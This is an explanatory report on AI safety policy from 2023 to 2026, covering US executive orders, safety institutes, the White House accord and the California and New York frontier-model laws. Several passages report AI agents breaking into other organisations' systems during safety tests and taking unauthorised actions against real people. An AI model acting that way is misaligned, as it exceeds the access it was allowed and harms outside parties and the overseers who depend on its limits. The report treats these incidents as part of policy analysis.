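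A restriction that covers rivals also needs a way to check that they comply. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study by Michael Vermeer (2024) for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that governments have controlled physical things far more successfully than information. Nuclear-style rules might suit AI if it poses serious and widely recognised dangers, takes great resources to build, and relies on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Large data centres full of specialised chips meet the last two conditions fairly well, but a finished model is a file that people can copy, and governments don't yet agree on the danger.

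AI safety advocates may have less time than earlier campaigners had. Meselson worked on biological weapons for six years before Nixon's announcement, and death penalty abolitionists needed 21 years to get from their first victory in the Commons to a permanent law. The GM campaign took over a decade. Even Nunn-Lugar, which passed in weeks, relied on research that Carnegie had begun funding in 1983. All of these advocates could lose, wait and try again with much the same proposal, because anthrax and hanging hardly changed in the meantime. AI developers release new models every few months. A bill that defines dangerous models by their size or cost can be out of date before it reaches a vote, and an advocate who spends six years building a relationship with a future national security adviser may find that the important decisions have already been made.

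## Executive action on AI, from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

An executive order is one of the few legal instruments a government can produce as fast as companies release new AI models. A president can sign one without a committee hearing or a floor vote, so a small coalition has to convince only a few officials, or one person the president trusts.

The five-stage bill in the earlier example had a 33% chance of passing. At the same odds of 80% per stage, an executive order that needs approval only from the president's staff and the president has a 64% chance. But a later president can revoke it by signing another order. If an order lasts two years on average and a statute lasts ten, an attempt at the order yields about 1.3 expected years of the policy, compared with about 3.3 for the statute. The order is still the better choice if the danger is likely to arrive before Congress would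 act.

Presidents can use executive orders to impose requirements on companies only under a power that Congress has already granted, and they can't spend money that Congress hasn't approved. They can also use orders against safety rules, as Trump did when he told his officials to challenge state AI laws.

### Two letters in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites Pew polling in which 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT within four months. The other four in ten had not, and very few people can have had a settled view on how to govern the models behind it. The speed of progress alarmed officials even though nobody could point to a disaster, since OpenAI released a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

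Two open letters in 2023 drew attention to the risks of advanced AI. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed the letter, but no laboratory stopped. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

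The executives could sign the May statement because it asked for nothing specific. This made it weaker as a demand but probably more useful to officials, who could cite it to sceptical colleagues without defending a pause. With their signatures, governments heard much the same warning from the people building the systems as from those who wanted to slow development.

### Who advised London and Washington

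In Britain a few people outside the civil service had a lot of influence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the May statement. His government had already put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in the Financial Times that April against the race to build what he called "God-like AI". In November Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

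The institute's job was to test advanced models and study their risks, but it had no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Companies gave it access because they had promised to and because a prime minister had asked them in front of other governments.

The White House also began with voluntary commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023 on matters such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. According to a White House fact sheet reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, convened a further group of companies that September. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, and Ben Buchanan, an academic who became the White House special adviser on AI, did much of the work on the subject. Reed later told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about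 a rogue AI and that it had given him more to worry about. As with the novel that Kissinger passed to Nixon, it is hard to say whether the film changed the president's mind or fit what he already believed.

Politico reported in December 2023 that researchers at RAND, an outside think tank, had also helped shape the order's reporting requirements. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously worked in Biden's White House. Critics saw this as a wealthy donor buying influence. RAND responded that officials had asked for its help, as they usually do when inside advocacy succeeds.

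The companies' wishes are harder to establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that he would support an agency to license the most powerful models. Some smaller developers suspected that licences would mostly protect OpenAI. Neither the licensing agency nor the pause sought by the signatories of the March letter came about.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Its binding part rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. That threshold was roughly five times the estimated computing used to train GPT-4, so the requirement covered future models and probably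 none on sale at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

The order required companies to report alarming test results but did not forbid them to release the model. Most of the other provisions were instructions to federal agencies. They covered testing guidelines and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, but also civil rights, workers, privacy and immigration. Safety researchers may have dominated the discussion of frontier models, but the White House had clearly listened to others too.

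The Commerce Department set up the American AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Like its British counterpart, it depended on the companies' consent. By autumn 2024, the two had become the core of an international network that also included institutes or offices from Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia, France and the European Union.

### Revocation and new names

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular but hadn't finished it. As a result, the reporting requirement, the only part of Biden's policy that companies had to obey, disappeared more completely than the rest.

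The British and American institutes continued under new names. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and, as Kraus reports, announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The United States later renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of the center's new tasks was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, although Biden's officials had founded the institute to find out whether models were dangerous.

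Kraus allows that the renaming of the British institute might have been mostly cosmetic, and later events support him. In the summer of 2026 the institute was still testing the leading models. It disclosed that two of them had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. In the United States, reviews of new models again take place within the Commerce Department. Unlike a reporting duty, an institute has staff, a budget and working relationships with companies to protect it, because a new government may find them useful.

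### Did the order make AI safety a partisan cause?

Some people who favour AI rules think Biden's order did their cause lasting damage by tying the testing of dangerous models to a Democratic president and to Democratic ideas about race and gender. They have some evidence. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order and accused it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship. Kraus thinks Republicans who had come to see "safety" as a euphemism for left-wing policy might distrust all talk of AI risk.

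Research on state legislatures gives a reason to expect this. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states and studies of four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad support in both parties between 2019 and 2022, when AI was not yet associated with either party. Sponsors could avoid a partisan fight by relying on academics as witnesses and by choosing which existing policy field to put a bill in. Cooperation became harder as AI was linked to subjects already associated with one party, as lobbyists became better organised, and as legislators moved from soft measures to stronger ones. The 2023 order linked AI to such subjects by putting model testing alongside civil rights and labour policy, and it went beyond soft measures by using emergency powers to enforce some of its provisions.

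But the study can't show that the order caused the split. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, and the survey closed in early 2022, well over a year before Biden signed the order. Trump's revocation of the order isn't good evidence either, because he cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on the same day and would probably have included one on AI whatever its contents.

The timing abroad also counts against the charge. France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act by late 2023, long before Trump's return. France had itself proposed such rules eighteen months earlier, but since then it had gained a promising AI company, Mistral, whose founders included a former minister who warned that the act could kill it. Money and fear of falling behind can turn a government against safety rules even when American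 party politics plays no part. The same pressures can turn a Democrat, such as Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, who signed one of the country's major state AI laws in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

Ordinary voters don't divide neatly by party on AI, and 63% of Republicans backed a pause bill from two left-wing legislators. The 2023 order probably made the word "safety" toxic among some Republican officials, which would have mattered to any group with the word in its name. It seems to have done much less damage to the underlying idea. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which the government examines frontier models before their release, and his officials called it "innovation and security".

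### The June 2026 order

Mondaq attributes the change to new models, among them Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale. This gave officials who did not care about the safety movement a reason to want early access to such models, since one that could break into banks could also break into the Pentagon.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI czar, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead. Twelve days after rejecting the order, he signed a weaker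 version in private.

When few people decide a policy, one person can also block it. Officials had spent weeks on a text, and Sacks, who no longer held the job, could apparently stop it in an afternoon. How much difference he made is uncertain, because Trump already disliked regulation and might have balked anyway, but that dislike also meant Sacks probably didn't need to be very persuasive.

The final order creates no new duties for companies, but it asks them to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that it may keep secret. Lawyers disagreed about how voluntary this would be in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but emphasised how much machinery it created, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model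 Security* (2026) said it could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. A company that wants government contracts might also hesitate to refuse.

On 4 August the White House showed leading companies the detailed framework, which it did not plan to publish. Nolan reports that only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed it. The framework seems to apply to closed models and exclude models that anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that Washington worries about most. A source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that help determine which models the framework covers.

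The secrecy annoyed people who agree on little else. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the framework was effectively a licensing regime. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Advocacy groups argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the framework to write good law. Safety groups had won acceptance for testing before release, one of their oldest proposals, but couldn't find out what the tests were.

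### The agent incidents and the call for a slower pace

The framework addressed what people might do with a powerful model, but that summer's incidents involved actions by the models themselves. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and then Meta disclosed that their models had also got into other organisations' systems during safety tests, because the tests were misconfigured. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that companies often took weeks or months to disclose such breakouts, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

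The most prominent calls to control the speed of development then came from inside the industry, where AI company employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees are useful witnesses because they know the systems and many would lose money if their employer slowed down. An official might still discount the letter, since many people join these companies because they already believe AI is dangerous.

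On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the essay.

Both companies began with evaluators because a company can let in outside experts without losing customers to its rivals. A company that slows down alone bears all the losses while competitors catch up, so each may prefer that everyone slow down and still keep its own pace. Slowing down together requires an agreement, but an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can be illegal. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed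 antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development. Only a government can easily solve both problems, so even selfish executives have a reason to ask for government action.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has a less generous explanation. He warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would work as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Executives could easily have both motives. Embedded evaluators would be cheap for Anthropic and a burden for a start-up with thirty employees, but they would also give outsiders information that only the companies have now.

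Trump was not persuaded, and by 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also made his usual argument about China and said that existing laws could deal with people who misuse the technology.

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days later Trump hosted the executives at the White House and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

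- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any attempt by a model to get into systems it shouldn't
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and repairs them
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both

As Crowell & Moring point out, the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding", but no regulator can fine a company for breaking it.

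The accord is close in form to the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in July 2023, before his order. It goes into more detail about who inside a company answers for safety. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories. The main difference is in the orders that followed. Biden's staff treated the commitments as a first step and had a partly binding order ready three months later. In two orders on 29 September, Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and to put public services on one website with a chatbot. The new term has not caught on. In a recent poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

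| Measure | What it asks of companies | Binding? | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's commitments, 2023 | Test models before release and protect them from theft | No | Led to the 2023 order |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Report training, security and test results above a computing threshold | Yes, for reporting | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| British and American institutes, 2023 | Give testers access to models | No | Both continue under new names |
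| Trump's order, June 2026 | Offer models for review up to 30 days before release | No | Reviews have begun |
| Accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, auditors and board oversight | No | Signatories have set dates for December 2026 and January 2027 |

The administration argues that a voluntary accord might have some force. Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the federal personnel office, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete. He and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to the board make securities law relevant. A company that tells investors an auditor has approved its controls when the auditor hasn't may face a fraud claim, and directors who ignore a bad report take a legal risk. The FTC, which can act against deceptive claims to consumers, has opened an investigation into several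 AI companies.

Those laws do constrain companies, but only narrowly, because they punish false statements. A company that sets itself an easy standard and honestly reports meeting it has deceived nobody. Much therefore depends on the auditors, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from a stricter system, but her question is fair because the accord leaves the companies to choose and pay their own inspectors.

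In 2023, most Americans had barely begun to think about AI safety. By the time of the 2026 accord, more than eight in ten wanted independent safety standards that companies would have to meet. Yet the 2023 order was partly binding and the accord isn't binding at all. If public opinion determined executive action, the accord would be the more binding of the two. The views and contacts of the president's advisers explain the difference better. Biden's advisers already took catastrophic risk seriously and knew the researchers who studied it.

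Trump's advisers disagreed, and none of them had the dominant voice. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still advising Trump in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The outcome suited the sceptics best, but it also suited companies that wanted to show they were doing something. The incidents and the public's alarm did have an effect, since Trump had rejected guardrails on 14 September but evidently felt he needed something to sign by the 29th.

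### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Ferguson, Michael and Kupor. Ferguson and Michael are both wary of new regulation, and none of the four comes from AI safety research. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, a background that fits the administration's faith in audits and boards.

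The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the charter requires the force to look for ways to respond to incidents under existing powers. A recommendation for new legislation is possible but unlikely.

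The report is advocates' best available chance to influence policy. Trump told the force to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. The force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability". A group with a short, specific proposal on the last of these could still get it into the report. However, Michael is designing the system companies will use to report incidents, and he is among those who worry about slowing companies down.

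The force has already changed its policy on incidents. In October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. A month later, according to a Bloomberg article relayed by Shorouk News, officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that firms would be more willing to come forward.

The two approaches are more compatible than they seem. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company D, being caught hiding one costs it C, and the chance of getting caught is p. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident whenever D is greater than p × C. If disclosure costs $10 million and exposure $50 million, it stays silent unless it thinks outsiders have at least a 20% chance of finding out. A liability shield that cuts the cost of disclosure to $2 million lowers that threshold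 to 4%. A threat lowers it too, by raising C. Neither helps much if p is close to zero, and so far p has depended largely on independent researchers who happened to look. Embedded evaluators, the first item on Amodei's list, would raise p, but the accord doesn't mention them.

Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The dates make failure easier to see, since a journalist can ask in February whether each company has an auditor, but the companies still decide what the auditor must look for.

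### The dialogue with China

Talks with China could in principle weaken Trump's main objection to regulation. In September he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Days later he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing the technology. The two positions are compatible if the channel is only for emergencies, like a hotline.

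In mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed a way to notify each other of serious incidents, but that senior officials were still contacting each other directly. Bessent also hoped that the countries would share methods of testing advanced models. He appears repeatedly in these accounts as the official who wants some form of oversight. He has an advantage over outside campaigners because he travels with the president and few people would suspect a treasury secretary of wanting to hold back American industry.

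Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

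The agreement on weapons resembles one that Biden and Xi reached on keeping AI out of nuclear decisions. Presidents who disagree on most other issues have accepted this kind of limit, perhaps because generals on both sides already want to stay in charge and no AI company loses revenue from it. A limit on training larger models would have neither advantage, and the two governments have announced no talks on one.

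## State AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the main safety rules that carry fines for frontier developers come from state legislatures. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, followed 1,102 AI bills in 2025 and found only a dozen on AI safety, compared with 320 on deepfakes. With so few safety bills, individual sponsors can have a lot of influence, and the best documented of them is California's Scott Wiener.

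### How SB 1047 reached the governor

Wiener represents San Francisco, where many AI researchers live. In 2023 he went to "AI salons" where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology, according to a New York Times article quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, adds that a former girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to Wiener, after planning what to say on the drive to Wiener's office. We can't tell from these accounts what convinced Wiener, but they suggest that a state senator is fairly easy to reach.

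The bill's three sponsors also helped shape it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund probably supplied much of the technical expertise. Encode Justice, founded by teenagers, brought young activists. Economic Security California Action cared more about sharing the benefits of AI, and wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use. Alexander thinks somebody made a deal to put both sets of goals into one bill.

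The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train and exceeded the computing threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Critical harm included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to assess the model before using or releasing it, and could not release it if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

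A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen these requirements. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding wages, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

The committee's staff thought these duties were "not onerous". The committee's amendments made the bill stricter by requiring outside audits from 2028 and removing an exemption for models that developers had judged to be safe.

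Two months later, the bill passed another committee after being weakened to please the industry (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists the main changes. The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave most of its powers to the attorney general. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", a looser standard than "reasonable assurance". Lying to the state about safety was no longer a separate crime under the bill, and the attorney general had less power to act before any harm occurred. A new $10 million threshold protected people who spend less than that adapting an existing model.

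Anthropic proposed some of these changes and then gave the bill measured support. Musk also supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, as did the state Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. Among researchers, Bengio and Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li argued that its shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models. The committee's staff had already said in June that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch, and the August version limited the requirement to models under the developer's control.

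The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May 2024. Sources disagree about the two later votes. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records an Assembly vote of 48 to 16 on 28 August, whereas the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15, probably because a member switched sides after the result was announced. The Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to the bill history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), or by 29 to 9, according to Wiener's office.

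Seven Democrats voted against the bill in the Assembly and two Republicans voted for it, according to the Journal. Overriding a veto would have taken 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. Supporters had enough votes in the Senate but were six short in the Assembly. Even 54 might not have helped, because California's legislature has not overridden a veto since around 1980.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

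Newsom argued that the bill could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. He also objected to the lack of evidence and to the bill's disregard for how people use a model.

Alexander finds this absurd. Opponents had feared that the bill would cover small models, and supporters had promised that it wouldn't, so hardly anyone wanted it vetoed for exempting small models. He is right about that, but many people did believe that the state should regulate how people use AI and not its development. The large developers made that argument, and Representative Zoe Lofgren of California wanted legislators to address harms such as discrimination and deepfakes first.

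SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a better reason to doubt his veto message. It also selects models by the computing power used to train them, and it applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If selecting by size had been the decisive problem with SB 1047, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well.

Alexander's anonymous sources credit Ron Conway, a technology investor and longtime ally of Newsom, with persuading him to veto the bill. Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and rallied other technology donors behind him. Alexander also names the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as influential opponents. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, criticised the bill publicly and cited Li's opinion of it. These accounts of who influenced Newsom are suspicions held by the bill's supporters, and nobody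 has published what Conway said to him or how much it mattered.

A more ordinary explanation is that Newsom may have worried about losing AI companies without any donor telling him to. He boasts in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the people who knew him well enough to raise that worry in private were mostly investors. Alexander attributes the defeat to his opponents' greater experience. They had spent decades building political influence, and the safety movement had hardly existed that long.

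### SB 53 and the experts' report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state. Supporters of SB 1047 expected little from it because Li, a prominent member, had opposed the bill. The group's June 2025 report, whose motto was "trust but verify", surprised them. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had rejected, though it barely addressed legal liability.

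The second campaign involved many of the same people. Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice) sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Nathan Calvin, who had worked on the first bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was now at Encode.

They also followed some advice from an opponent, Dean Ball. After the veto, he had suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency, and working on one at a time. SB 53 began that way in January 2025, with whistleblower protection and CalCompute. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 in May, according to the official history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener added the transparency rules in July, once he could present them as the experts' recommendations. By then the bill had passed four Senate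 votes with no votes against it.

San Francisco Public Press considers the July draft the strongest. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee then put the bill on its "suspense file", a list of bills that the committee decides on in private. When the bill came out on 29 August, it no longer included outside audits, even though they were one of the report's main recommendations and would not have started until 2030. The revenue threshold for most duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

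More changes followed on 5 September. One made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 people killed or injured to 50. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing how he chose 100, and his spokesman later said, "We had to pick a number." The other changes weakened the bill. Companies would no longer have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, unless somebody was hurt or killed. A thief who has the weights can train the model's safeguards away. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

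Nobody has taken responsibility for the cuts. Wiener told Public Press that he couldn't remember many of the details, and his staff said they were "unable to answer" questions about who had edited which line. His spokesman said the governor's office, companies, advocates and academics had all taken part in the discussions. The cut to audits is the most revealing, because it removed one of the main recommendations of Newsom's own experts. Their report gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill, but others still influenced what was in the bill.

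The Assembly passed the resulting bill by 59 to 7 on 12 September. The Senate, where the bill had faced no opposition in May, agreed by 29 to 8 a day later. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The two bills compared

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Assess each covered model before use or release, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow that plan |
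| Liability | Attorney general can seek damages and court orders, and in some cases fines | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Audits | Outside auditor every year | None required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours, if an incident clearly raises the risk of critical harm | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days; stolen weights count only if someone is hurt or killed |
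| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly in who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Under SB 53, each company writes its own plan, and the state can punish it for departing from that plan but not for writing a weak one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047.

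Enforcement is also harder under SB 53. SB 1047 gave the attorney general the full safety plan, while SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, and no official has the right to see the redacted text. Because the law doesn't require auditors, the state will mostly learn of violations from companies or whistleblowers. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers who were contractors as well as those who were employees, but Public Press reports that the final version leaves contractors out. MultiState's summary, however, says the law protects both.

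Public Press also points out that a $1 million fine for an event with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life. That is a bit unfair, because victims can still sue under ordinary law, and the published plans may help them. A judge deciding what counts as reasonable care could compare a company's plan with its competitors' plans, or with what the company actually did. Still, the fine itself will hardly deter the five companies that the law was expected to cover (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), which had a combined market value of almost $5.7 trillion.

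### What company backing bought

Anthropic was the only one of the five to support SB 53 publicly before Newsom signed it, and it gave Wiener's office technical help. Its support must have helped rebut the claim that no serious developer could comply. But Anthropic had also supported SB 1047, though less warmly, so its backing can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed.

The change in the opposition is a better explanation. In 2024, 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ran a very public campaign against it. Some opponents claimed, misleadingly, that developers could go to prison if other people misused their models. A year later, most of the complaints were about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws, and companies made them mainly in Wiener's office. Google, which had opposed the first bill, took no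 public position on the second. OpenAI wrote to Newsom, but instead of demanding a veto it asked him to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

Ball, who had been one of SB 1047's best-known critics, also shifted his position. By late summer he thought SB 53 was worth passing and had about a 75% chance of becoming law.

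The concessions probably explain some of this calm, since liability had been the industry's main complaint and SB 53 never included it. It is less clear that the later cuts helped. No company announced that it would drop its opposition if the audits were removed, and those audits were five years away. Calvin said of the remaining critics that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy". By August the industry was also spending heavily on election campaigns through new political committees, so it may have been quieter in Sacramento because it had found other ways to get what it wanted.

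Whether the trade was worth it depends on how much of the law's value survived. If a strong bill has a 20% chance of becoming law and a weak one has the 75% that Ball gave SB 53, the weak bill is the better choice when it does more than about 27% as much good as the strong one (20 divided by 75). People who think most of the benefit comes from publication requirements and whistleblower protections will say that SB 53 easily meets this threshold, while those who think a safety plan is worthless until an outsider checks it will say that it does not.

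The calculation leaves out the effect on later laws, which supporters rely on heavily. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project describes SB 53 as "evidence-generating policy" because companies reveal what they do and what goes wrong, and legislators can then write better rules. Critics fear that a governor who has signed a weak law will consider the subject closed, and that companies will treat the law as the most any state may require of them. New York and Illinois have since given each side an example.

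### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored the RAISE Act.

It was the stronger bill on several points. Companies would have had to report incidents that showed a greater risk of critical harm even if nobody had been hurt, including the theft of model weights and models acting without a user's request. State officials could have read the parts of a safety plan withheld from the public, except those protected by federal law. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

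Supporters of the bill were then in an awkward position, because New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill after both chambers have passed it. The sponsors can refuse, but the governor can then veto the bill. This gives the governor a much stronger bargaining position than Newsom, who could talk to legislators while they were still amending a bill but had to accept or reject it as written once it reached him.

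Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. Their changes, made early the next year, reduced fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Much of the new text came from SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The legislature kept some provisions that California lacks, including a 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

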